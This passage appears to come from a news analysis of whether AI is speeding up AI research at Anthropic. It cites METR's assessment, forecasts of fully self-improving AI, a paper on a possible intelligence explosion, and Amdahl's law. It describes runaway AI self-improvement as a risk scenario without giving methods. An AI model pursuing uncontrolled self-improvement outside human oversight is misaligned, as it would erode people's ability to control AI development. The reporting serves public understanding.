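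In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. METR's later, higher estimate doesn't contradict them, because training compute was still growing. METR found only that it had not grown faster than before. A self-sustaining process would keep accelerating even if compute and the number of researchers stayed fixed, and no company has tried holding them fixed.

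Others expect the feedback to strengthen soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed drastically faster progress since the summer, and in September he called on the industry to slow down. That month Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, in a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He also points out that Greenblatt, a careful forecaster, had been too cautious in expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

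METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major obstacle over the next 12 months. But it had no confidence in this conclusion, and said its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. The role of people is also uncertain. METR found that Anthropic's research still advances mainly through people working with AI assistance, and McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

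AI can speed up research a great deal without making those contributions alone, because every cut in the human share of the work raises the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this by concentrating on full automation.

Another year of data would help to show whether AI has given Anthropic a fixed boost or whether each improvement in AI is speeding up the next. If the boost is fixed, Anthropic's models should gain about as many points on its index in the year to October 2027 as in the year before. If each improvement is speeding up the next, they should gain clearly more, although a larger supply of chips could also cause this.
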